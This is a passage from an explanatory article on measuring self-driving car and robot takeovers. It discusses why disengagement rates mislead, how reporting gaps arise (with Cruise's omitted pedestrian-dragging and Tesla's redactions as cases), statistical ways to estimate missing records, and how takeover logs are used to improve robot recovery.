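Pony.ai's decline looks the most impressive but is probably the least trustworthy, because all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that were driving about 10 miles a day. Several events over so few miles make the starting rate very high, so almost any later rate will look like an improvement. The concentration in two vehicles also seems to conflict with the finding that no cars were worse than others, although 43 events among 23 vehicles may be too few to tell.

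Unlike the annual averages, these models account for mileage and time, but they still treat all disengagements as equal. If Cruise's drivers gradually came to trust the cars and took over less, the model would show the same 7% improvement.

### What would have happened without the takeover?

A company can get round some of the driver's influence by replaying each takeover in a simulator. Engineers reconstruct the scene from the car's log, start just before the driver took over, and let the software carry on. Templeton recommends this in his article for Robohub and credits Waymo with doing it. He lists what the replay might show:

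- The driver was nervous and nothing was wrong.
- Another road user caused a tricky situation.
- The car would have done something undesirable but not dangerous.
- The car would have done something dangerous but got away with it, such as drifting out of an empty lane.
- The car would have hit something, with consequences ranging from nothing to a death.

The replay would not give a single answer, because other people's behaviour is uncertain. One solution is to run each takeover many times with slightly different assumptions. Suppose the cautious driver's 22 takeovers each get 100 runs. Nineteen never end in a collision, two do so in 10 runs each, and one does so in 60. The probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8 expected collisions per 10,000 miles, which is a more meaningful measure of reliability than the count of 22 takeovers.

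If the simulator sorted dangerous situations from harmless ones perfectly, the cautious driver would have 1.9 necessary takeovers per 10,000 miles and the relaxed driver 1.6, so the sixfold gap between them would almost vanish. The remaining difference still favours the relaxed driver because engineers don't replay dangerous situations in which the driver didn't take over. To find those, they would also have to examine a random sample of ordinary driving.

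A simulator can't reliably show what would have happened without a takeover just by replaying the log, because the log records how other people reacted to the human driver. If the driver braked and a cyclist then moved into the gap, replaying the cyclist's recorded path against a car that didn't brake could produce a collision that would never have happened. The simulated cyclist has to react to the car, so the result is only as good as the model of how cyclists behave.

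The simulation can also leave out things the car failed to detect. Templeton noticed a few disengagements in Waymo's report in which the perception system had missed something. If engineers build the simulation from the list of objects that the software detected, a pedestrian it missed won't be in the scene, and the simulation will show no collision even if the car drives through the spot where the pedestrian was standing. Someone has to check the raw camera and laser data and add the pedestrian to the scene.

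Templeton wrote that Waymo's cars drove much farther between necessary interventions than the 11,000 miles per disengagement it reported for 2018, but that the company had not published the longer distance for a long time. Outsiders can make little use of an unpublished number from the company's own simulator. This may be one reason California's new rule requires companies to report a takeover after a malfunction, whatever their simulations predict.

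### Do takeovers predict crashes?

Takeovers appeal to statisticians because they are much more common than crashes. Templeton estimates that human drivers have a minor bump about once every 100,000 miles. At that rate, Nuro would have had one or two bumps in 2025, compared with the 244 disengagements it had. If two fleets drive the same distance and one has 12 crashes while the other has 24, that is only just enough to show that the first is safer. A fleet with Nuro's mileage would take nearly eight years to have 12 crashes at the human rate.

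Hong and colleagues use disengagements to represent reliability, and *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the disengagement rate as a proxy for it. The link between disengagements and reliability is an assumption in both papers. Testing it would require crash data and more than a direct comparison of crash and disengagement figures.

Take the cautious and relaxed drivers again, and suppose that a quarter of the dangerous situations without a takeover end in a crash.

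| Per million miles | Takeovers | Crashes with the driver | Crashes after the driver leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious driver | 2,190 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Relaxed driver | 360 | 10 | 50 |

During testing, the fleet with more takeovers has fewer crashes. If the drivers had been equally cautious and one fleet had had worse software, the fleet with more takeovers would have had more crashes. A study that pooled many companies could therefore find a positive correlation between takeovers and crashes, a negative one, or none. Neither fleet's takeover rate would have predicted the figure that matters most, the 50 crashes per million miles once the car drives alone.

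A fair test would follow one company's cars on the same routes, with the same driver instructions and software, before and after the drivers leave. Nobody could run this test with California's data, because the disengagement reports covered only testing.

Comparing Waymo's disengagement rate with its crash counts can be misleading. According to Consumer Watchdog, the company's disengagement rate in California improved in 2025. In the same year, its reported crashes in Los Angeles County, most of them minor, rose from 69 to 219. The Los Angeles Times attributes the rise to the growing number of robotaxis. These figures don't show that fewer takeovers led to more crashes, because the crash figures are totals rather than rates and the two sets of figures cover largely different driving.

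Some crashes probably have little to do with anything a takeover rate could measure. Waymo has reported 186 crashes in the county so far in 2026, and its car was stopped in 82 of them. A stopped car can still be partly responsible if it stopped abruptly or in a bad place, but in many of these cases a safety driver would have had nothing to correct.

Pan and colleagues recommend keeping collisions and disengagements separate without an explicit model of severity. They also note that takeover counts leave out hazardous behaviour that nobody interrupts, which seems right. Within one company, with stable routes and instructions, a rising rate of necessary takeovers is probably a real warning, but there is little reason to trust the raw rate to predict crashes across companies.

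### When the rate becomes a target

California's figures attracted attention partly because they were, according to Claims Journal (2020), the only standardized measure of the technology available to the US public. Journalists used them to rank the companies every year, and the companies objected. Chris Urmson of Aurora complained in *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* that people had treated the data as a "report card".

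A company can improve its takeover rate by driving more easy miles. Suppose its car drives 90,000 miles in a city, with a takeover every 1,000 miles, and 10,000 miles on motorways, with one every 10,000. That makes 91 takeovers, or one per 1,099 miles. If the company adds another 100,000 motorway miles, it has 101 takeovers in 200,000 miles, or one per 1,980 miles. The published figure has risen by about 80%, although the car is no better on either kind of road.

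The company could also lower its rate by asking its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. In the earlier example, replacing the cautious driver with the relaxed one cut takeovers by 84% but quadrupled the number of dangerous situations that the driver didn't stop. This is the worst effect of making the rate a target, because the people put at risk include pedestrians.

Honest development can raise the takeover rate. In a blog post quoted by The Robot Report, Waymo called disengagements "a good thing" when its cars enter new territory or learn new skills, because each one reveals a problem to solve. It said it deliberately looks for challenging places. Waymo had an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because a test programme that never needs a takeover has probably stopped testing anything difficult.

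Very large changes in the takeover rate are harder to dismiss as gaming. Zoox went from one disengagement about every 1,700 miles in 2019 to one every 60,682 in 2025, a 36-fold improvement. Easier roads and more patient drivers could explain part of that, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

To detect smaller changes in reliability, a company could drive the same set of routes every month, give its drivers the same instructions, and report those takeovers separately from the rest. Engineers might tune the software to those streets, so someone else should choose the routes and replace a few of them each month.

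## Why are records missing or inconsistent, and how can the gaps be handled?

Monthly takeover counts from the same routes won't show a reliable trend if some takeovers never reach the log, or if the share that does keeps changing. Records can be lost at several points between the takeover and the published file, and small losses add up. The table shows a hypothetical fleet of delivery robots that needs help 200 times in a month and loses 10% of the remaining records at each point.

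| Where the loss happens | Example | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | A passer-by lifts a robot over a kerb | 180 |
| Nobody saves the data | The rolling buffer overwrites it | 162 |
| The company decides that the event isn't reportable | The operator only nudged the robot | 146 |
| The company doesn't file a report | Each of two teams thinks the other has filed | 131 |
| The report is incomplete | It describes the collision but not what the robot did next | 118 with a full account |
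| The published version omits details | The company marks the description confidential | 106 with a full account |

The public file would contain 131 of the 200 events, with full details for only 106. The company could restore most of the later losses from its own data, but events that left no record could not be recovered.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). This fallback may have added to her injuries.

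Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with California's utilities commission. The firm didn't interview the regulators, so the report's account of their meetings with Cruise is one-sided, but it describes in unusual detail how information moved inside the company.

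| Time | Event or record | Did it include the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 p.m. | The crash | |
| Minutes later | Cruise receives a 14-second video | No |
| 3 October, 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video from nine cameras is ready | Yes, but nobody receives a notification until 6:28 a.m. |
| 2:23 a.m. | A contractor's photographs are in the incident database | Yes, as a trail of blood |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts a message to colleagues | Yes |
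| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA by video call | No, the video doesn't play to the end |
| Early afternoon | Cruise sends NHTSA the 45-second video | Yes |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its one-day report | No |
| 10 or 11 October | Cruise files its ten-day report | No |
| 3 November | Cruise files an updated report | Yes |

Cruise had recorded the dragging within hours, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the first briefings. The notification was delayed by four hours because the system was designed to process the collision video first but alert people only once it had finished with all the other data from the car.

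Cruise was also slow to interview the remote assistants who had been connected to the car, and only did so on 10 and 12 October. According to the interviewer's notes, one said "you could see and hear the bumps", but Quinn Emanuel couldn't speak to these assistants to check the notes.

The company had assigned a paralegal to write the one-day report, and he said he didn't know about the dragging. His colleagues edited the draft, in one place changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding what the car did after it first stopped.

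For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates and how the pedestrian was. A colleague who dealt with the police replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and, after checking the incident database, reported that there were no updates. Under Cruise's procedure, he needed approval only if he decided that something had changed, so nobody reviewed his conclusion that there were no updates.

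Some employees also thought the form asked only about the collision. That reading is hard to defend, because the instructions ask for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Others assumed the video would be enough. The video did show NHTSA what had happened, but anyone who later counted crashes using the written descriptions would have missed the dragging.

The state DMV had even less in writing. The state's crash form includes a written description, but Cruise decided that the form applied only to cars with a testing permit, and this car had a deployment permit. Cruise instead relied on a meeting on 3 October. Most of the Cruise participants said they had shown the 45-second video, though with connection problems, but the DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer couldn't determine which account was right.

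Two Cruise employees recalled that the presenter had told the DMV about a "minimal risk condition". Even if he did, a regulator would have no reason to infer from that phrase that a car had dragged someone. A log that recorded only "minimal risk condition reached" would leave out the same fact.

### Findings and penalties

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and weak coordination, but concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish intent to mislead regulators. However, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) that Cruise had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation.

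Cruise's admission is stronger evidence about its legal responsibility than an internal review it commissioned. But the admission was part of a deal that lets Cruise avoid prosecution if it meets its obligations for three years, and it doesn't show that the paralegal knew what was missing. A company can therefore file a false report even if the report's author believes it.

| Authority | What it penalized | Amount |
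|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Withholding information for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Leaving the dragging out of two reports | $1,500,000 |
| Federal prosecutors | Providing a false record | $500,000 |

The California Public Utilities Commission based its penalty on a rate of $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to its ruling. Cruise first offered $75,000, or ten days' worth, but Claims Journal (2024) reports that it eventually agreed to the maximum. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. Losing its driverless permit in California probably hurt the company more. The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October 2023, after learning about the car's second movement from another government agency.

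NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the September 2024 settlement, states that Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added necessary details to four of them, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The order doesn't give the number of reports Cruise reviewed, so four could be a large or small share. It also dates the ten-day report to 11 October, while Quinn Emanuel dates it to 10 October.

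### What Tesla's crash descriptions revealed

Tesla reported its robotaxi crashes to NHTSA but withheld the descriptions from the public, saying they contained "confidential business information". Tesla didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. According to Electrek, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems that had every description redacted.

Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (February 2026) gave the number of crashes, but the public file lacked descriptions of them, so readers could not tell whether none, some or all of the 14 happened under remote driving.

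Later that year, Tesla released its descriptions of all 17 crashes reported up to March 2026. They revealed the two crashes in which remote operators had driven cars into a fence and a barricade, but also included much that was favourable to Tesla. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. EVWire, an electric-vehicle news site, notes that several cars were standing still when a vehicle, scooter, bus or pedicab hit them. In other cases, Engadget reports, robotaxis clipped the mirrors of two vehicles and hit, but did not kill, a dog that ran into the street.

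EVWire gives an average speed of 5.9 mph, but this may include the stationary cars. If five of the 17 cars were stationary and counted as zero, the other 12 averaged 8.4 mph. Tesla also wrote the descriptions itself, and the Cruise case shows how much a company can leave out. The descriptions are far better than nothing, but any judgment about fault should also draw on video or sensor data.

Redaction may be much more common in Tesla's reports on driver assistance. ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge* claims that Tesla redacted 99.9% of the descriptions in 3,763 crash reports, along with the software versions, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. These figures need checking. ArenaEV says the reports go back to 2019, but NHTSA's order dates from 2021. The 17 released descriptions are also 0.5% of the total, more than the 0.1% ArenaEV counts as unredacted,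 so its count must either exclude them or predate their release.

### How gaps distort a rate

Missing records don't always ruin a comparison. If a company records half of its events, regardless of what happened, its event rate will be half the true rate, but the trend and the mix of events will be about right. The trouble starts when some events are more likely than others to reach the file. The expected number of recorded events is then

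R = Σ pᵢNᵢ

where Nᵢ is the true number of events of type i and pᵢ is the chance of recording one. A change in R can come from either.

Suppose a fleet has 80 minor events and 20 serious ones every year. At first it records 25% of the minor events and 90% of the serious ones. Then a manager persuades operators to record more of the minor events.

| | Minor | Serious | Total | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
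| What happened each year | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Recorded in the first year | 20 | 18 | 38 | 47% |
| Recorded after minor recording rises to 75% | 60 | 18 | 78 | 23% |

The recorded event rate has doubled because the fleet now logs minor events, although the robots are no less reliable. The first year's records make the average event look more serious than it was because they leave out minor ones. Someone who compared this fleet with one that still leaves them out would favour the other company, even though its records are less complete.

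Embarrassment can make an event less likely to be recorded, which is the opposite of severity's effect. Suppose the company was at fault in ten of the 20 serious events, and it records only five of those but nine of the other ten. It then appears to be at fault in 36% of serious events (five of 14) instead of 50%. Some of the most serious events are also the most embarrassing, so it may be impossible to tell which way a file is biased. In Cruise's case, the crash was too serious to go unreported, but the detail that reflected worst on its car was missing.

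Missing fields make totals uncertain. If 40 of 100 crash reports have redacted descriptions and six of the other 60 mention a remote driver, the total mentioning one could be anywhere from six to 46. An analyst who assumes that the redacted reports are like the rest would estimate ten, but that assumption fails if companies tend to redact the crashes they least want to discuss. Treating a redacted description as a "no" is worse, because a company can then improve its figures by redacting more.

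### Estimating what two sources missed

An analyst can use two separate records of the same events to estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose a company's operators write tickets for 80 takeovers in a month, while telemetry, the data that robots send back automatically, shows 100. After matching the records by time and robot, the analyst finds 64 takeovers in both sources.

| | In telemetry | Not in telemetry | Total |
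|---|---|---|---|
| **Ticket** | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| **No ticket** | 36 | unknown | |
| **Total** | 100 | | |

The company knows about 64 + 16 + 36 = 116 takeovers. To estimate the unknown number, start with the tickets. Telemetry caught 64 of those 80 takeovers, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all takeovers, then its 100 are 80% of the total, which must be 125. In general,

N = n₁n₂ / m = 80 × 100 / 64 = 125

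where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events in the two sources and m is the number in both. About nine takeovers are therefore missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

The estimate has a margin of error. An approximate standard error is

√(n₁n₂(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m³) = 4.2

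so a 95% interval runs from about 117 to 133. This allows for chance, but not for a failure of the method's main assumption, that appearing in one source doesn't make an event more or less likely to appear in the other.

The estimate is too low if both sources tend to miss the same events. Suppose passers-by also freed stuck robots 40 times that month. The operators never heard about it, and the telemetry showed only a short pause, so neither source counted these events as interventions. People actually helped the robots 165 times, but the estimate is still 125 because the tickets, telemetry and overlap have not changed.

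Smaller differences also cause problems. The next example has 100 serious and 100 minor events. Both sources record 90% of the serious events, while tickets record 30% of the minor ones and telemetry records 40%.

| | True number | Tickets | Telemetry | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Minor | 100 | 30 | 40 | 12 | 100 |
| Calculated together | 200 | 120 | 130 | 93 | 168 |

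The combined calculation misses 32 events because the events found in both sources are mostly serious, which makes both sources look more complete than they are. Estimating each kind of event separately solves the problem here, but it can't reveal the robots that passers-by freed, because neither source recorded them.

The estimate can also be too high. If the clocks disagree and the analyst fails to match ten of the 64 shared takeovers, those ten look like 20 separate events, the overlap falls to 54, and the estimate rises to 148. Using the same event number in both systems would prevent this.

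The best second source is one that misses events for different reasons than the first. Complaints from pedestrians would be more useful than another sensor on the same robot, since they might reveal events the company's systems ignore. When NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians in October 2023, it listed four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media. Cruise's filing doesn't show whether the company had to report those two.

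### Which remedies would close the gaps?

Numbering every event makes some omissions visible. If a regulator receives records 57 and 59, it can ask for 58. The vehicle has to assign the number when control changes, before anyone decides whether the event is worth reporting. Numbers assigned when a company files a report are much less useful, because an unreported event never gets one.

Mandatory nil reports, in which a company confirms that it has nothing to report, take little effort, but they are reliable only if someone has checked. California requires them, but NHTSA no longer does. Cruise's ten-day report was in effect a nil report, and it was wrong because one person misunderstood a short message. A better form would require the company to state who checked the vehicle data, the remote staff's notes and the video, and when.

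Tamper-evident storage protects records after someone has saved them. One method gives every record a short code calculated from its contents and the previous record's code:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, record n)

Here H is a hash function, which produces a completely different code if even one character changes. If someone alters record 58 in a log of 100, the codes from 58 onwards no longer match. The company has to deposit the latest code with an outsider regularly, because otherwise it could alter a record and recalculate the codes that follow. This would settle a dispute about whether somebody edited a log. It would have helped little in Cruise's case, because the company had the correct video but didn't describe what was in it.

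An outside audit is the most direct way to find that kind of omission. The auditor would take a random sample of takeovers from the raw vehicle data and check whether each one is in the reports and described accurately. If all 100 takeovers in a sample pass, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of all takeovers are missing or wrong. Sampling from the company's list of incidents would be easier, but it would miss any takeover left off the list.

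NHTSA's settlement imposed something in between. For two years, Cruise had to report regularly on its operations, including:

- the number of vehicles, the miles driven and the mode of operation in each postal area
- material software updates
- known traffic violations, including those for which nobody issued a citation

These reports would give NHTSA the exposure figures and software history that its ordinary crash reports lack. Unfortunately, it took a penalty to get them from even one company. NHTSA and Cruise had to agree on which software updates and observed violations the reports would cover, but the settlement doesn't require an outside auditor to check that Cruise reported them all.

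Protected reporting lets employees correct the record without risking their jobs. Quinn Emanuel heard second-hand accounts that someone in the DMV meeting was relieved when the regulators didn't ask about the dragging, and in one account he said "we dodged a bullet". Another employee was uncomfortable with such comments, and a protected channel to the regulator might have brought the facts out within a day. Such a channel could also help operators like those in the NASA team's logs, who bore responsibility for technical failures. The protection should cover the person who reports the event but leave the company fully liable, or companies could use it to escape penalties.

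Shared definitions reduce the number of events that companies leave out because they read a rule differently. In its final rules, California DMV matched its definitions of remote assistant and remote driver to SAE International's standard after the industry objected to the earlier wording. This should make remote sessions easier to compare across companies and states. Shared definitions don't prevent every omission, though. Cruise's employees decided that reporting the collision was enough, even though the federal form already asked for post-crash details.

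If a regulator could adopt only two of these measures, event numbers and random audits would probably be the best choice. Skipped numbers show where records are missing, and audits check whether every event that should have been logged was given a number.

### Confidentiality and cost

One of companies' two main objections to fuller records is that competitors could learn from them. This is reasonable for some fields. A list of software versions and dates, for example, could show how quickly a company fixes its problems. But the regulator could replace each version's name with a random letter, so that readers could see that four crashes involved version K without learning anything else about it.

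Trade secrets are a much weaker reason for withholding the basic facts of a crash. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing that a remote operator drove into a metal fence, and other companies did not redact every description. If a description contains a trade secret, the company could redact that sentence and still state who was driving, what the vehicle hit and whether it moved afterwards.

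Privacy is a better reason to withhold some material. The Cruise contractor who photographed the scene had instructions to bring in his phone instead of posting the images to the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the pedestrian. Reporting that a car dragged her doesn't require publishing pictures of her. A written sentence protects her privacy better than a video and is easier to search.

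The other main objection is cost, which companies had raised against disengagement reports. The DMV also dropped a plan to make makers of heavy driverless trucks list all their specific routes, because the lists would be hard to maintain as fleets grew. In response to the loss of detail, the department says it will still receive monthly or quarterly data and can ask about particular incidents. However, it can't request details of an incident that nobody has reported.

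Random sampling would take less work than full reporting and avoid this problem. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 takeovers a month, ten of them serious, and a full account of each takes a person 30 minutes to write. Writing all of them would take 500 hours, or about three full-time employees. The company could instead have software record the time, place and change of control for every takeover, and write full accounts of only the ten serious ones and a random 5% of the rest. That would be about 60 accounts, or 30 hours' work. The regulator should draw the sample after the month ends, so that the company can't know in advance which takeovers it will have to explain.

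## How do takeover logs improve recovery?

Engineers can start preventing repeat takeovers once they have full accounts of the serious ones and a small random sample of the others. They can find out why the robot needed help and fix the cause, or train the robot on what the person did. Either approach can help the robot handle the situations in the logs but make it worse at tasks it used to manage.

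### From a logged failure to a fix

The engineering approach is to choose the events, find their causes, change the system, replay the same cases, and look for new failures. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, did all of this with a simulated robot that drives round a kitchen and handles objects. Its policy completed 80% of simple tasks but only 19 of 100 longer jobs of 2 to 15 steps each. If every step had an independent 80% chance of success, about 41 of the jobs would have succeeded. The robot was therefore also failing at things the simple tasks didn't test.

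For each of the 81 failures, the researchers looked for the earliest error that the robot never corrected and that kept it from finishing the task. If the robot misses an object and never picks it up, the cause is the grasp, even if the log also shows a failed attempt to put the object down. If it picks the object up on the second try and then puts it in the wrong place, the cause is the placement. Coders can use this rule to decide how far back to trace a failure.

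OpenAI's coding agent Codex suggested causes for the failures, and people checked them. Three reviewers all chose the same class for 26 of 30 sampled failures. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.86. Overall, 17 failures came from planning, 21 from navigation or standing in the wrong place, and 43 from handling objects.

Wang and colleagues then added four fixes, one at a time, and replayed the same 100 jobs from the same starting states. They left the policy unchanged.

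| Fix | Intended for | Failures that became successes | Of these, the intended kind | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and images from demonstration videos | Planning | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Memory of earlier camera images | Planning | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Moving the base closer to the target | Navigation and position | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Small corrections to the gripper's position | Handling | 10 | 9 | 3 |

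In 29 of the 40 recoveries, the fix matched the type of the original failure, so the diagnoses seem to have been useful. Moving the base had the largest effect, and is the only one of the four fixes whose effect is hard to attribute to chance. The robot shifts by up to 25 cm if the target is more than 75 cm away, and plans a new place to stand if the target is more than a metre away.

The finished system completed 47 of the 100 jobs. Compared with the original, it turned 30 failures into successes and two successes into failures. But handling failures rose from 43 to 47. The system fixed nine of the original 43, but 12 jobs that used to fail at planning or navigation now got far enough to fail at handling, as did one job that used to succeed. A manager who tracked only handling failures could easily conclude that the gripper fix had made handling worse.

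The researchers developed the fixes on these 100 jobs, so the replay could overstate how well they work. They therefore tested the finished system on new scenes, where success rose from 18% to 49%, and on a real robot, where it rose from 5 of 20 trials to 13. These results are convincing, although the new scenes used the same 20 kinds of job. Using a different policy can also raise success without diagnosis. One from Xiaomi completed 44% of the original jobs and 45% of the new ones without any of these fixes.

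### When a fix breaks something else

*From Routes to Steps* (2026) tested a recovery mode for a simulated robot that follows directions in ordinary language. The mode starts when the software predicts that the robot needs to recover. In the 791 episodes where this happened, the success rate rose from 35.8% to 40.5%. The mode turned 121 failures into successes, but it also turned 84 successes into failures, which is 30% of the episodes that would have succeeded without it.

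Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, derive the condition for such a change to break even:

r ≥ 1 − s(1 − b) / b

Here b is the success rate before the change, s is the share of failures that the change fixes, and r is the share of earlier successes that it preserves. For the navigation robot, b was 0.36 and s was 0.24, so the recovery mode had to preserve at least 57% of the earlier successes, and it preserved 70%.

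With the same recovery mode, a robot that already succeeds 95% of the time would have to keep almost 99% of its successes to avoid lowering its overall success rate. A mode that helps an unreliable robot can therefore reduce the success rate of a reliable one, so engineers should repeat the test whenever the underlying policy improves. They also need to replay successful episodes, which a log of takeovers alone doesn't contain.

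### Help from museum visitors

A museum changes every day, so engineers can't repeat the same conditions there as they can in a simulated kitchen. Lindsey, a tour-guide robot, has worked in a museum in Lincoln, England, since 2018 and has travelled more than 1,300 km. When it had a problem, it asked visitors for help. *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment* (Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, 2023) analyses 11,325 failures from January 2019 to October 2022.

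| Failure | What Lindsey asked for | Events | Visitors helped | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone had pressed the emergency button | Release the button | 340 | 166 | 166 |
| The bumper detected a collision | Give the robot a slight push | 3,525 | 3,220 | 3,220 |
| The robot was stuck near an obstacle | Drag it away | 1,631 | 1,085 | 706 |
| The robot didn't know where it was | Ask staff to return it to its charger | 121 | 39 | 7 |
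| The robot was in an area that staff had closed to it | Ask staff to push it out | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| Visitors walked away | Nothing | 470 | | |
| Visitors ended the interaction | Nothing | 5,194 | | |

Half of the events counted as failures were visitors leaving or ending the interaction, some probably because they had seen all they wanted to. In the other 5,661 events, visitors helped in 80% and the robot recovered in 72%.

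The record for buttons and bumpers is perfect partly because of how Del Duchetto and colleagues defined success. They counted any help with these as successful because it let the robot move again immediately, but a robot that had been stuck had to reach its destination for the recovery to count. If the same standard had applied to the bumper, some of those 3,220 recoveries might have been failures.

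The researchers conclude that asking for help is still worthwhile with the harder failures, because successful recoveries outnumber the cases in which nobody helps. This is true of the three harder kinds combined (713 recoveries against 657 cases without help), but only because the robot was usually stuck near an obstacle. When it was lost, asking visitors to find staff led to a recovery in only 6% of cases. Messaging staff directly would probably have worked better.

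Engineers might also use the log to make the most common request less frequent. After a collision, Lindsey's software could release the motors by itself, but it waited for a push as a signal to continue. The robot might instead back away slowly and check for obstacles. Engineers would have to weigh the benefit of fewer requests against the risk of the robot moving while someone's foot is against the bumper.

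In an earlier European project called STRANDS, robots would wait and retry, or retrace their last few movements, before asking anyone for help. About a third of failures still needed human help.

The Lincoln group had also developed software that learns to detect navigation failures and repeat the recoveries that a person demonstrated (Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and colleagues, 2018, *Do Not Make the Same Mistakes Again and Again*). It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from similar past examples. After 40 observations of failure states, the software detected more than 90% of failures in two test scenarios and recovered from more than 90% of those, or over 81% of all failures. The detection rate doesn't account for false alarms, in which the robot would start a recovery when nothing was wrong.

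The group later had Lindsey adapt its behaviour in the museum so that visitors would be less likely to stop or abandon an interaction.

### Training a robot on corrections

A robot that learns only from good demonstrations rarely sees a mistake, so it learns little about how to recover from one. Takeover logs help by recording what a person does in the situations the robot actually gets into. This idea goes back at least to DAgger, a 2011 method that collects an expert's actions in states the learner has reached.

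*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a working routine for training robot arms with takeover logs. The robot first learns an initial policy from a person's demonstrations of the task. It then starts work while an operator watches, takes over when the robot seems about to fail, and hands back control afterwards. Software labels every step of the log, trains a new policy on all the data so far, and gives that policy to the robot for the next round.

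The labels matter because some steps deserve more attention than others. Sirius calculates a weight for each class of step c:

w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

P(c) is the class's share of the log, and P*(c) is the share the engineers want it to have in training. The table applies Sirius's rules to an invented log.

| Label | Steps it covers | Share of log | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
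| Demonstration | The person's original examples | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot | The robot's own actions, including those after it regains control | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Pre-intervention | The robot's last 15 actions before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Intervention | The person's corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Training then adjusts the policy π to maximize the average of

w(c) log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses the logged action a in situation s. In this example, a correction has about 11 times as much influence as an ordinary robot action. The actions just before a takeover have none, because the operator presumably stepped in when they were going wrong.

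Fifteen actions take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time. A slower operator who needed four seconds would leave about 15 bad actions labelled as ordinary robot behaviour, and the robot would learn to repeat them. The right cut-off therefore depends on the operator, which is another reason to record who took over.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks, including fitting gears onto shafts. They report that it improved success over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. In the simulated tasks, the policy did worse when they treated any of the special classes as ordinary robot data. Giving corrections half the training weight worked better than giving them a larger or smaller share.

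More recent work suggests that adding more examples of recovery keeps helping, but by smaller amounts. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), a robot trained on 50 demonstrations of success and 20 of recovery recovered in 28 of 80 trials. Adding 100 human demonstrations of recovery raised this to 42. Adding 600 raised it to 60, though the last hundred of these contributed only two more recoveries. Mixing the same 600 examples directly into the training data, without the study's method, produced 50 recoveries.

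### What takeovers add to ordinary training

A robot that improves after training on takeovers might have improved just as much with extra training on its old demonstrations. *FailPoint-X*, the collection of simulated takeovers, separates the effect of the takeovers from the effect of extra training. It contains one policy's recorded failures, with takeovers for some of them and the rest reserved for testing.

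The start of a failure is hard to pinpoint, so an annotator marked an interval instead of a single moment. Each interval ran from the earliest frame in which the failure might have begun to the frame by which it had certainly happened. For a dropped mug, this might be from the first sign of slipping to the moment the mug leaves the gripper. The intervals were meant to last 10 to 40 frames, or half a second to two seconds.

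Software then chose ten random frames within each interval. The simulator restored the exact situation at each frame, and an operator tried to complete the task from there, repeating the attempt if necessary. The random starts cover both early and late takeovers, but because the operator never chose when to step in, the data can't show how well people judge when to do so. One person did all the annotation in 5.4 hours and all the driving in 14 hours.

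The table compares the original policy with four ways of training it further, each using the same number of updates. The recovery tests used 240 failures that the policies hadn't trained on, from the three easier difficulty levels. The tests of ordinary success used fresh starts at all five levels. Both had a 60-second time limit.

| Further training | Recovery after a failure | Success from a fresh start |
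|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Old demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
| Takeovers | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Takeovers and demonstrations, half each | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Takeovers and failures, weighted by estimated value | 53.5% | 19.7% |

Training on takeovers more than doubled the recovery rate, while extra training on demonstrations barely changed it. The two differ by 29.4 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 45), which is unlikely to be chance. Adding the failures and a more elaborate learning method raised the rate by only another 1.5 points, which could easily be noise.

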